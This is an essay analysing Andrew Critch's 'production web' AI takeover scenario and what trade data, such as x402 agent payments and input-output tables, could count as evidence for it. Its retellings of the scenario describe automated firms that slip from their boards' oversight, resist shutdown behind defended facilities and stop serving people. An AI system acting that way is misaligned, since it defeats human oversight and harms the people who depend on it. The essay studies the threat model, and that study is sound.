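# Agent-to-agent trade as a test of machine-run economy scenarios: what scale, growth and composition would count as evidence

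## The production web and the question of how to test it

The production web is a scenario from research on the risks of artificial intelligence in which automated companies come to supply one another so fully that their network can run without outside input. From then on, the companies have less and less reason to serve people. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, named the scenario and told it as a short piece of fiction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" refers to a world with many powerful actors, where no single AI system takes over.

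The production web story was speculative in 2021, and most of it still is. But software agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, can now pay for things by themselves. The x402 protocol, which appeared in May 2025, gives them a standard way to do so, and its payments are recorded on public ledgers where anyone can count them. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, Noah Hodge (2026) counted nearly 199 million payments worth about $53 million in total. Whether these payments are evidence of a production web depends on what the story claims and on what else could have produced the same numbers.

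### From management software to a closed network

In the first version of the story, which Critch labels 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology firms use it to build "management assistants", software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff for them. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive, while firms that make little use of it fall behind.

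The most automated firms respond faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively, and a small economy then develops through trade among mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. A new kind of manufacturer joins them, whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together, these companies can operate without input from outside firms. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of the companies, and the workers have left with very generous retirement packages.

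As the companies make deals with each other ever faster, banks run at human speed become too slow for them, so they switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators were already struggling to understand how these firms produce so much so cheaply, and without transactions in ordinary money, their audits now find very little. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Courts can't help either, because antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods.

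In Critch's story, the companies' goals amount roughly to maximising production, although a large and opaque set of trained parameters actually steers them. People eventually agree that these goals conflict with human survival, but by then the facilities are too well defended, and people depend on them for too many basic needs, for anyone to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which humans need and machines do not, dwindle until humans can no longer survive.

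For most of this story, people are better off than before. The story predicts falling prices and fast growth, so neither can count as evidence against a production web. For a long stretch, the network also sells outsiders a great deal even though it could run without them. An observer at that stage would see thriving consumer markets and would notice something odd only by looking at where the companies buy their inputs.

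### Why it does not matter which firm goes first

The argument does not depend on any single step in the story. Critch calls the underlying pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, a course of events that tends to play out whichever agents perform which parts of it. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives if different people lead at different moments, or if one person gets distracted and has to catch up. In the production web, competitive pressure to produce keeps events on course. Critch likens this pressure to a control loop that favours faster and more powerful ways of producing and eliminates slower ones, including human labour. If a company's board insists on human managers, the company loses business to a rival that does not, and the automation goes ahead at the rival.

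To make the point he retells the story twice with the roles changed, and all three versions end the same way. In version 1b, engineering is automated first. Engineers use a coding assistant to automate their own jobs, and some companies use it to write negotiating software because they need more deals. The software that decides what to build next comes later, from a company already in the web. In version 1c, the companies never abandon banks, because some banks automate themselves and keep up. Regulators also do more, demanding detailed reports on what the companies and their banks spend and how the spending benefits society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow them or lose ground. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

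In a much faster version, 1d, a company gives away bargaining software to generate a large number of transactions in its new digital currency and so raise the currency's value. The trade begins as promotion, but by the second year the resulting organisations are covering the Earth with factories.

Under version 1c, a production web could form entirely inside the regulated banking system, so the failure of a digital-token payment protocol such as x402 would not refute the scenario. *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023), drops the currency step and summarises the mechanism in four stages. First, AI spreads while it is useful to its users. Competition then pushes institutions to hand over control, both by automating internally and by preferring to deal with other fully automated companies, since those deals close faster. Next,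 people fail to agree on when to slow down. Finally, once the loop of production has closed, the companies inside it have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. Of these claims, the preference for automated partners comes closest to a prediction about trade data.

A reader who otherwise thought very highly of the post objected that nearly all its scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can revolt. If such resistance to change is common, the process may stall halfway or take decades. Dense trade among machines also wouldn't show that people had lost control of the proceeds. An automated firm that still pays its profits to human owners, who spend them as they like, would trade just as quickly, and with the same partners, as one that had escaped its owners.

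Critch cites Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) as a forerunner of the idea of companies that need no people. *Ascended Economy?* imagines a car-battery maker that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with algorithms and robots, then comes to be owned by an algorithmic fund, and finally sells only to other such companies, for their trucks. Alexander doubted his own scenario because the first companies must sell to people and later ones to those companies. He therefore argued that a loop that excludes people, such as a steel firm and a maker of mining robots that sell only to each other, should arise only by accident.

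In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to culture and the state. They argue that all three serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thinking, and that this dependence can fade without any AI system seizing power. People might then stay rich while directing a shrinking share of the economy or, in the worse case, be unable to afford necessities.

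### Four kinds of machine purchase

The word "agentic" covers many kinds of purchases. When the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced a new body to govern x402, one supporting statement listed booking travel, restocking inventory and buying computing power together as things agents now do. These transactions can be very different, depending on who makes the choices on the buying and selling sides.

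| Purchase | Who chooses | Who sells | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person shops through an assistant | The person, with software helping | Usually an ordinary shop | Each purchase |
| A script pays a fixed bill | Nobody at the time; a programmer did so in advance | Any seller | The rule, once |
| An agent buys from a human-run firm | The agent | A firm whose staff set the offer and the price | The task and the budget |
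| An agent-only transaction | Agents on both sides | An agent that makes the offer and agrees the deal | At most the limits each agent works within |

Standards already exist for shopping through an assistant. Hodge describes one from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe that lets users complete a purchase inside a conversation, and one from Google for verifying that the user authorised what the agent bought. These standards change the checkout process, but the customer is still a person.

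A script that buys the same data feed every hour involves no person or decision at the moment of payment. Companies could automate bills this way long before language models existed. However, Hodge points out that a script and an agent leave identical records on a public ledger, so a raw count of machine payments includes both.

The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) describes a recent example of an agent buying from human-run firms. The marketing agency Hype gave an agent a sample assignment to prepare a campaign for the launch of a protein bar. The agent bought social media research from one provider and eight campaign images from another, making nine payments within a budget that Hype had approved. No one at Hype needed to approve each image. But both sellers were ordinary companies, and the work served a human client.

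In an agent-only transaction, software agents on both sides choose, agree and pay, and no person approves the individual deal. The tools for this exist. *x402 payments*, developer documentation from Base, the blockchain where most x402 payments settle, explains how to have an agent run a service that charges other agents. But if a developer fixed the service and the price beforehand, the seller is closer to a vending machine than to an agent, and the purchase belongs in the third row of the table.

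Only the last kind is the trade Critch's companies do with each other. A single such deal is weak evidence, because it doesn't show where the chain of purchases ends. Two agents could negotiate over the images for the protein bar campaign, and the chain would still end with a person who buys a protein bar to eat. Economists use the term "final demand" for goods and services that people or governments buy for their own use. In a production web, the purchases increasingly lead back to other companies in the web.

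### Buying a forecast for one cent

The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released x402 in May 2025. The x402 Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, has governed it since July 2026. The name comes from a long-unused status code in HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic. Code 402 means "Payment Required", just as code 404 means that a page does not exist.

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026), a security study, uses the example of an agent that needs weather data. The agent sends the seller's server a request, as a browser would for a web page, and the server replies with code 402 and a price of 0.01 USDC. USDC is a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of one US dollar, so the price is one cent. The agent signs an authorisation to pay that amount from its wallet and resends the request with the signed authorisation attached.

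In the sequence described in Coinbase's *How x402 works*, the server first has an intermediary, called the facilitator, verify the payment. If the payment is valid, the server does the work and then has the facilitator settle the payment. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee itself. One cent moves from the agent's wallet to the seller's, and the server delivers the forecast. The completed payment, as recorded on the blockchain, is called a settlement.

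A one-cent example is realistic. The most common x402 payments are between one and ten cents, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*, a German news report on a study by the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis. Card fees often make payments that small uneconomic. Usually, a developer gives the agent a budget and nobody confirms the individual payments, according to the same report.

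A researcher who later reads the blockchain can see which wallet paid which, how much, when, and through which facilitator. The forecast leaves no trace there, because the request and reply happened on the ordinary web. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, separate three roles that are easy to confuse when counting transactions. The payer is the wallet that signs, the facilitator broadcasts the transfer, and the operator controls the wallets. One operator may control many payers and recipients, and the chain doesn't record this, so a transfer between two wallets with the same operator can look exactly like a sale. Purchases and settlements also need not match one to one. In the Mastercard pilot, The Block reported, sellers could collect signed payment vouchers and redeem them later in batches.

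So far, this bears little resemblance to the moment when Critch's companies stop using human-run money. The payments are similarly fast and need no human approval. But the token tracks the dollar, and any outsider can download the payment records, whereas in version 1a the switch to digital currency keeps auditors from seeing what is happening. The protocol now also supports cards, and the Linux Foundation lists Visa, Mastercard and American Express among the members of the protocol's governing body. That looks more like version 1c, where existing financial institutions adapt.

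### How far an observation should move belief

A fact can fit the production web perfectly and still say almost nothing about whether one is forming, if the fact was just as likely anyway. The likelihood ratio makes this precise. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves belief where it was. Higher ratios raise it and lower ones reduce it, by a simple rule:

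odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a production web is now forming. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 changes the odds to 3 to 9, which is a chance of 3 in 12, or 25%.

Suppose a production web is forming in 10 of 100 imaginary worlds, and an observation turns up in 60% of those 10 worlds and 20% of the other 90, a ratio of 3. The observation then turns up in 6 worlds with a web forming and 18 without, so the chance that a web is forming, given the observation, is 6 out of 24, or 25%. A second observation with a ratio of 3 would raise that to 50%, but only if it is independent of the first; five news stories that repeat the same blockchain count are one observation.

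We therefore need to identify observations that are more probable if a production web is forming than if firms are only automating their purchasing.

The second possibility, ordinary cost-cutting, explains a lot. A company that lets agents buy data, images and computing time because this costs less than a purchasing department will generate more machine payments every year, many of them tiny and made without a person's approval. A production web would generate such payments too. If rapid growth in machine payments has a 90% chance of appearing with a production web and an 80% chance with ordinary cost-cutting, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, which raises a 10% belief in a production web to about 11%. Strictly, the 80% should be the chance of seeing that growth if the production web hypothesis is false for any reason, including someone paying their own wallets to inflate a count.

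Finding little agent-to-agent trade in the payment data of 2026 can lower the probability that a production web is forming now, but it hardly changes the probability that one will form eventually. Critch's slow stories open with "Someday" and give no date, and a web that begins to form in 2035 would leave no trace in the 2026 data.

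## What each step of the scenario would leave in the data

Nearly every step of Critch's story would leave a trace that an outsider could measure, but almost all of those traces could also come from ordinary business. Showing that they came from a production web takes further evidence, which is usually harder to get. The table follows version 1a and adds the changes from 1b and 1c where they matter.

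| Step in the story | What an observer would see | Ordinary explanation | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software replaces managers or engineers | Fewer of them per unit of output; slow adopters lose sales | The software is good value | Whether firms that let people overrule it lose business |
| Automated firms close deals faster | More contracts, shorter negotiations | Cost-cutting | Purchases that no human customer's order explains |
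| They trade in materials, land, construction and power | Machine purchases of physical inputs | A building boom to serve paying customers | Who ends up with the output of the new plants |
| Their software improves itself | Less spending on outside developers | Firms bring the work in-house | Whether they keep running if an outside supplier withdraws |
| Workers leave with generous packages | Payroll falls while output rises | Ordinary automation | Whether the saved wages reach owners and customers or pay for more plant |
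| Firms leave the banks, or the banks automate | More token payments, or faster bank payments | Lower fees | Whether firms still need ordinary money for wages, taxes and dividends |
| Some countries loosen their rules | GDP and exports boom there | Competition for investment | Whether a government that tightens its rules can enforce them |
| Boards lose control | Owners' instructions have no effect | Bad management | Clear orders to stop or pay out fail at many firms |

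### From the manager's office to the power station

The order in which jobs disappear is weak evidence, since it differs between versions 1a and 1b. Comparing similar firms that do and don't require a person to approve the software's decisions would be more useful. In the story, the firms that require approval lose business. If they keep their customers for years, the competitive pressure that drives every version is weaker than Critch assumes.

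Faster deals alone would not show that an economy is machine-run, because any company hopes to get them from automated purchasing. When a bakery chain's agent orders flour in two seconds instead of two days, people still eat the bread. The final customer is harder to find when an automated builder orders steel for a factory that makes machines for another automated builder. One such purchase is still weak evidence, because ordinary companies also build ahead of demand. A chipmaker starts work on a plant long before anyone orders the chips, but its lenders expect later sales to repay them. A plant that has run for years without any of its output reaching a person or a government, even indirectly, would be stronger evidence.

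The early trade in Critch's story is in physical inputs such as materials and power, which a network needs to rebuild itself. Even a thousand agents could not replace a burned-out server if they traded only research and images, the goods bought for the protein bar campaign. Automated firms buying land, steel and electricity from one another would therefore be stronger evidence than any number of extra data purchases. It would still be ambiguous during a boom in data centres, when human-run companies buy the same inputs to serve paying customers.

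The labour statistics would show wages falling, but the generous retirement packages might keep household spending up, and there would be little poverty.

Once firms move to digital money, the share they convert to ordinary money is a test of whether they still pay people. Taxes and most wages and dividends require ordinary money, so a firm that earns tokens and still has people to pay must convert some tokens. If a firm earns and spends tokens for years but converts almost none, it apparently has few people left to pay. The test works less well for USDC, because a worker or shareholder can keep a token worth a dollar.

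The last steps leave the clearest traces, but these are the least useful because people can already see what is happening without a statistical test when companies keep operating after their boards order them to stop, or when farmland and drinking water run short.

### Why total volume is a poor guide

Total payment volume depends heavily on how many companies a chain of production passes through. Suppose one agent sells cleaned data for 60 cents to a second agent, which sells an analysis for 80 cents to a third, which sells a finished report to a human-run firm for $1. The ledger records $2.40 of payments for a report worth $1. If one company owned all three agents, the ledger would record $1 for the same work and the same customer. National statisticians avoid this double counting by leaving intermediate purchases out of GDP.

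The same arithmetic can hide a production web. If Critch's companies merged into a single firm, they would have no reason to pay each other. Recorded trade between them would drop to zero, but people would be no safer.

Economy-wide totals can also lag far behind changes inside firms. *Into the mist*, a February 2026 issue of Jack Clark's AI newsletter, summarises a review by the economist Alex Imas of research on AI and productivity. Studies of particular tasks found gains from modest to above 50%, but these had not convincingly appeared in aggregate productivity statistics. Imas's explanations include the cost of reorganising a business and the tasks within a job that AI cannot yet speed up. If ordinary adoption takes this long to show, flat national figures are weak evidence about whether a small group of firms has begun to supply itself.

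The composition of the trade is more informative. Two groups of firms could each make $10 million of machine payments a month. In one, agents buy images and data for marketing agencies, whose owners keep the profit. In the other, automated firms buy power, steel and robot parts from one another and reinvest the profit in more plant and equipment. Only the second group resembles Critch's story, and telling the two apart requires data on who buys, what they buy and where the profit goes.

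The surplus is the most important of these and the hardest to interpret. Many young companies reinvest everything for years with their shareholders' approval, so reinvestment alone doesn't show that the owners have lost control. The firm's response would be more revealing if the owners changed their minds and asked for the money, because an automated firm they still control would pay it out.

### Where the records would be, and who could read them

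The versions of the story differ on whether public records would show the trade at all. In 1a and 1b, the switch to digital currencies leaves auditors without a paper trail. But a digital currency can use a public ledger, like the one behind x402, which would give auditors plenty of records without showing what the parties bought or why.

Clark expects this difficulty to spread. He found cryptocurrency scams among the popular posts on Moltbook, a social network where tens of thousands of AI agents post and reply to each other, and asked what would happen once agents had a currency for trading with one another. He imagines people arriving in online places where agents trade in currencies designed for agents, and needing "translation agents" of their own to follow what is going on. Evidence about machine trade would then depend on whether the translators are reliable, and Clark worries that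 other agents might sway them in conversation.

In version 1c, the automated banks keep records in ordinary money, and governments fall behind even with the reports they demand. A researcher outside government would see less, because bank records are private. They would mostly see totals, such as the surge in GDP and export revenue in the countries with looser rules.

Version 1d, described in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, is the hardest case. Its actors are "decentralized autonomous organizations", programs that make deals in a new digital currency and take a cut of the profits. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. Government agencies with surveillance powers and executives who talk to other executives notice how much of the economy these programs influence, but many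 other people never do. Annual statistics would be published after the programs had begun building fortified factories.

A search of public ledgers therefore tests only the branch of the scenario in which firms pay each other in tokens that anyone can trace. Physical evidence covers more branches, because a factory needs a site, power and deliveries of material whatever currency it pays in, and some of this shows up in land registers, grid operators' records and satellite images. Missing records can also be a clue. Suppose a manufacturer used to sell $100 million of goods a year and record $60 million of purchased inputs, and now records only $10 million of inputs for the same sales. Perhaps it bought its suppliers, or is evading tax. But if its electricity use and deliveries haven't changed and it owns no new subsidiaries, somebody is supplying it with inputs it doesn't record.

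### Whether the scenario can fail a test

Critics could therefore call the scenario unfalsifiable, since machine trade in public records would be taken to confirm it and a lack of such trade could be explained by firms hiding it. Critch's central idea strengthens this objection. He holds that the outcome does not depend on who does what or when, so almost any sequence of events can count as another version of the scenario.

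If finding heavy machine trade on public ledgers would raise belief in a production web, failing to find it must lower that belief. The effect would be weak, though, because a web might use banks or private ledgers instead. Suppose, for illustration, that such trade has a 30% chance of appearing if a web is forming and a 10% chance otherwise. Finding it would raise a 10% belief to 25%. Failing to find it would multiply the odds by 0.7/0.9, lowering the belief only to about 8%.

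The best reply to the charge is that the early steps happen among visible firms. The first buyers of the management software are ordinary businesses with bank accounts, employees and customers. In Critch's scenario, the companies switch currencies only after they have started to supply one another and replaced most of their workers, so anyone looking would have years to notice the earlier changes.

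These early steps can provide strong evidence against the scenario but only weak evidence for it. Suppose that software widely replacing managers or engineers has a 95% chance of appearing if a web is forming, and a 60% chance if firms are only cutting costs. Seeing it would raise a 10% belief to about 15%. If it clearly weren't happening, the odds would shrink by a factor of eight and the belief would fall to a little over 1%. Strong confirmation would have to come from the middle of the scenario, when automated firms are already trading in land, materials and power but still keep accounts that outsiders can read. In version 1d that period lasts a few months at most, but the programs negotiate with human companies by email and buy computing power from them, so those companies have records of the early deals.

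In every version of Critch's scenario, automation increases and human control declines with it. The scenario would be hard to defend if firms became almost fully automated, traded mostly with each other for many years, and still did what their owners told them. Some of Critch's readers expected this outcome.

### The dispute over shareholders

In the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why companies run by aligned AI, meaning AI that does what the owners want, would pursue production for its own sake. Such a company would also automate fully, join the same network of trades and produce about as efficiently as possible. Competition explains why firms produce and save a great deal, he argued, but it doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. He could not see when the company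 would spend its resources against its shareholders' interests. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, reacted similarly. To her, each management assistant looked misaligned with its own user in the usual way, so the story did not seem to describe a new kind of failure.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that small shortfalls compound. A system that preserves 99.99% of what matters at each of a million steps preserves practically nothing by the end. He also described how the board of a well-intentioned company might lose some of its control over an automated chief executive. At first the two meet regularly, and the board corrects the executive's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to hold fewer of them, even after it warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. Companies' boards would all prefer to slow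 down together, but they fail to agree on it, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle.

Christiano was not persuaded that the machines would cooperate any better than their owners. Critch had suggested that the productive parts of each company would strike deals with their counterparts elsewhere and so overwhelm the human interests they were supposed to serve. Christiano asked for an example and offered his own, in which American and Chinese firms make widgets. He argued that an American firm that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that charged for it, so competition would weed out firms that gave it away. Critch replied that two monopolies could still agree to charge each other less when both gain. That is possible, but such a deal would also benefit both firms' shareholders, so it doesn't explain how the owners lose out.

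Another commenter questioned whether firms serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by polluting the place where its shareholders live, exploiting customers who also own its shares, or ruining a competitor in which the same people have invested. On this view, an automated firm could pay every dividend on time and still leave its owners worse off, so payouts are only a partial test of whether people benefit.

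Critch and Christiano agreed that competition would push automated firms towards heavy production and saving. They expect the same trade, so a complete record of who sold what to whom would not settle their argument, but records of how firms deal with their owners might. If Critch is right, we would expect boards to review automated decisions less and less often, and to say that they would rather keep the reviews but can't while their rivals skip them. They might also lobby for a rule that binds every firm. If Christiano is right, we would expect a board that asks its automated chief executive for more cash or more caution to get it, and the company to survive.

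Christiano is right that the story never identifies the decision by which an obedient firm stops paying its owners. Critch's account of the shrinking board meetings comes closest, but it describes a loss of supervision, which is easier to observe than a hidden change of goals.

### How fast reinvestment would shift the balance

Critch's deeper claim was that entities that want only more resources tend to outcompete entities that also want other things, such as good relationships with their children. Christiano replied that the effect is real but very slow. In his example, the average saver puts aside 99% of income and one person saves 95%. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

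The fall is in fact smaller if growth is proportional to saving. The person's wealth then grows at 95/99 of the economy's rate, so

share remaining = 10,000^(95/99) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 6,900 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.69

The share falls by 31%. The economy would have to grow roughly 28 million-fold for the share to halve. The correction strengthens Christiano's point.

At 3% growth a year, a 10,000-fold expansion takes about 310 years, and the person would lose around 0.1% of their share each year, which is too little for any statistical office to distinguish from noise. At 30% growth, the expansion takes 35 years and the yearly loss is about 1%. Christiano added that taxes already move far more than this from high savers to low savers. Low-tax countries might gain ground, as the countries with loose rules do in version 1c, but he thought this would happen even more slowly.

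The gap could be much wider, as Christiano acknowledged. He put the world's current savings rate at only 25%, while firms bent on growth might save close to 100%. If such firms began with 1% of the economy and earned the same return as everyone else, and the rest of the economy grew at 3% a year, they would grow at between 12% and 13% a year. They would reach a tenth of the economy in about 27 years and half in about 52. If they also earned twice the return, they would reach half in about 22 years. A change on that scale would show up in ordinary annual statistics long before it was complete.

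Critch accepted that supporting humans costs very little in the long run. He worried about an early advantage in productivity, and about people who care about other things but put their money into the most ruthless firms because those grow fastest. So if automated firms' share of the economy rose steeply within a few years, saving alone could not be the reason. Higher returns would show up in the firms' productivity and profits, and a rush of outside money in investment flows. If neither was large enough to account for the rise, the next thing to check would be whether the firms were keeping money that their owners had asked for.

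## When machine trade could sustain itself

An automated firm that kept all its profits would still have to buy inputs, and if people owned some of those inputs, it would have to earn money that people accept. A group of firms can avoid this only if it makes at least as much of everything as it uses up. The smallest possible case is the steel firm and the maker of mining robots in *Ascended Economy?*. Each firm's only input is the other's product, which it accepts instead of money if the terms are good enough. Scott Alexander imagined the pair filling the universe with steel and robots that nobody wanted. He gave no quantities, though, and whether the pair grows, stays the same size or shrinks depends on them.

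### What the two companies use up

An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, recounts that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. A table for the steel and robot companies needs only four numbers, invented here:

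| To make one | Steel used up | Robots worn out |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of steel | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Robot | 0.4 | 0.2 |

To make 100 units of steel and 100 robots, the companies use 10 + 40 = 50 units of steel and 30 + 20 = 50 robots. They finish the period with twice what they started with.

David Hawkins and Herbert Simon published the general test for such a surplus in 1949. For two industries it has two parts. Each must use less than one unit of its own product per unit made, which holds here (0.1 and 0.2). And what they have left after their own use must outweigh what they take from each other:

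(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.2) > 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.72 > 0.12

A pair that passes can deliver something to outsiders and still replace everything it used. To deliver one unit of steel, these companies would make 1.33 units of steel and half a robot, and use up everything except the delivered unit themselves.

The test shows that there is a surplus, and the table's largest eigenvalue shows how big it is. If the mix of products stays the same from one period to the next, the eigenvalue is the fraction of output that has to go back into production. For this table it solves

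λ² − 0.3λ − 0.1 = 0

which gives λ = 0.5. Half of the output replaces what the companies used, so if they reinvest everything, they can double each period. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the general case. As *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) sets it out, the system is closed, and its growth factor is the largest number ρ for which the total output of every good can be at least ρ times the total input. Here ρ is 1/0.5 = 2. A system with a factor below 1 contracts.

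If the technology were slightly worse, so that making a unit of steel wore out 0.9 robots and making a robot took 0.8 units of steel, the eigenvalue would be exactly 1, and the companies could trade at full capacity forever without growing. With any more waste, they would run down their stocks and stop, unless somebody kept putting money in. A payment ledger would look much the same for a while in all these cases, with two companies buying only from each other.

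### The missing 5%

Real steel needs iron ore. Say each unit of steel takes one unit of ore, people own the mine, and they charge 18 cents a unit. Steel sells for $3 and a robot for $4. To make 100 of each, the companies buy $150 of steel and $200 of robots from within the pair, plus $18 of ore. The self-supply share is the part of their inputs, by value, that comes from inside the group:

self-supply share = inputs bought inside the group ÷ all inputs bought = 350 ÷ 368 ≈ 95%

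Wages count as an input from outside, but these companies have no employees. They still depend on ore from outside, even though they look almost independent. They need ore to make steel, and steel to build new robots as the old ones wear out. To buy the ore, they have to sell people something worth $18 every period, such as six units of steel. To double their output, they would need twice as much ore.

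The self-supply share can also change while the companies' dependence on outside inputs stays the same. If the mine's owners raised their price to $3.50 a unit while steel and robot prices stayed the same, they would take the companies' entire surplus of $350. Growth would stop and the self-supply share would fall to 50%, but the companies would need as much ore as before. A high share therefore shows that outside inputs are currently cheap, not that the companies could do without them.

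An agent that writes market reports might spend $60 a month on computing and $40 on data, all from human-run firms. Even if it makes every payment without human approval, its self-supply share is zero, because none of that $100 goes to other agents. If a second agent takes over the data supply and spends $30 a month on computing to do so, the two together buy $130 of inputs, $40 of it from within the group. Their share rises to 31%, but both would still stop running if the data centre cut them off.

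The share depends on which firms the group includes, so anyone calculating it has to define the group first. Adding the data centre and its power company to the two agents would raise the share even if no one traded differently, and an entire national economy buys most of its inputs from itself. For the production web, the group should include only firms that run without people.

Small inputs of this kind already limit the robot industry. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that most components do not limit robot production. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement. The supply of reducers currently limits production to roughly 500,000 humanoid robots a year, about 30 times present output, though Epoch AI expects this limit to rise. A robot maker that produced everything else itself would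 still depend on its reducer supplier. A useful record of self-supply would therefore list each outside input separately, with how long the group could last without it and what it would take to replace the supplier.

### Can the owners of the mine stop the loop?

The economist Robert Murphy thought so, and answered Alexander in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), published by the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market think tank. He began with two points that he called quibbles. The first was that the laws of thermodynamics prevent any loop from reproducing itself perfectly without outside inputs, which is true and is why the ore matters. The second was that both firms could stay in business only if steel and robots always had the same market value, which would mean a return of zero. This follows if one unit of steel and one robot turn into exactly one of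 each. But in the example above, a unit of steel costs $1.50 to make, not counting the ore, and sells for $3, while a robot costs $2 and sells for $4, so both companies double their money.

Murphy's main objection was that robots can't make trillions of copies of themselves without human approval if humans own the raw materials. He compared a solar system full of robots to cattle overgrazing public land, and said that people who disliked it could assign property rights in space. His argument draws on the nineteenth-century economist Carl Menger's theory of value, which traces all prices back to final customers. Vineyards, for example, are expensive because people like wine. By the same reasoning, an automated company that pleased no customer would lose money.

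The ore example supports Murphy to a point, since the companies have to offer the mine's owners something every period. But he ends by allowing that machines could acquire resources by selling goods and services to the people who own those resources. In the comments under his blog post *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords*, Murphy (2016) answered a reader who asked what would then stop efficient robots from buying all the land and raw materials they needed. He compared the robots to enslaved people in America in 1855, who he argued could not have formed their own economy by accident because an owner first had to choose to free them. He allowed that somebody might one day release robots to explore the solar system, but thought humanity would hardly need to worry about that. The reader objected that a freed population might grow faster and gradually buy all the land while its former owners spent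 their capital and ended up living on charity, without anyone violating a property right.

The reader's point is a strong one, because companies that bought the mine would no longer need to sell to people to get ore. The mine in the example earns $18 a period, so owners who value it at 20 periods' income would sell it for $360. The companies make $332 a period after paying for ore, so they could buy it with a little over one period's profit. A single owner who knew what the mine was worth to them would ask for much more, but many competing owners probably could not. Murphy's safeguard therefore works as long as people keep their resources and rent them out or mine them themselves. It weakens if people sell the resources, whether by choice or because they have run out of other income. Automated firms' purchases of land, mines and power plants would be more informative than their purchases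 of what these produce.

Ownership can also be automated. If an investment fund run by an algorithm buys the mine, the ore comes from inside the group, although people may still hold shares in the fund. Alexander thought humans should always be the "stockholders of last resort", because people must have put up the first money, but he wasn't sure of the argument. He also described ways human ownership could end. A rich donor might set up an automated charity that funds mathematics and answers to nobody. Or a programmer might release a ride-hailing app that pays a bounty to anyone who lends it processing power, leaving no company for a government to close.

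The ride-hailing app would have no owner in charge, but it would still depend on people for drivers, passengers and computers. Conversely, a self-sufficient group of firms could pay everything it can spare to human shareholders, as in Paul Christiano's reply to Critch. Ownership records are therefore not enough to establish whether firms could operate without people, which has to be checked separately using supply records.

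### Economies where machines are the customers

Murphy's theory of value leaves open whether the final customer has to be human. In Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, the economist Anton Korinek treats people and machines the same way. Both absorb resources to maintain and multiply themselves, people as food and machines as electricity and parts, and both supply work. In the simplest version of his model, they do the same kind of work on a fixed amount of land:

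output = land^α × (human work + machine work)^(1−α)

Their numbers grow or shrink until output just covers everyone's upkeep. The result depends on who collects the land rent. In an example with one unit of land and α = 0.5, a machine does as much work as a person but needs a quarter as much upkeep.

| Case | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| People collect all the rent | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2 |
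| Machines collect all the rent | 0 | 16 | 4 |

Output is highest in the row without people. Korinek describes this case as a well-functioning economy in which machines produce only for machines, and he calls it a fallacy that an economy needs humans to provide demand. In the middle row, each machine earns just enough for its own upkeep. He remarks that such machines could even be legally free, "emancipated but broke", because the people who own the land receive everything else.

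The model is bleak partly because it assumes that the human population rises and falls with income, as it did before the Industrial Revolution. If people with land had few children, the middle row would contain fewer, richer people. The claim about demand doesn't depend on this assumption, because a machine that can pay for its own repairs creates demand for them.

Korinek also asks what happens as machines become ever more productive. The value of human work and the number of humans then tend to zero, unless one of three conditions holds:

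- Machines get no property rights, so people keep all the rent.
- Machines have no use for the land and other scarce resources that human goods require.
- Human labour is essential to something that machines cannot do without.

The last condition is the ore argument with labour in place of ore. It would protect people only until machines found a substitute.

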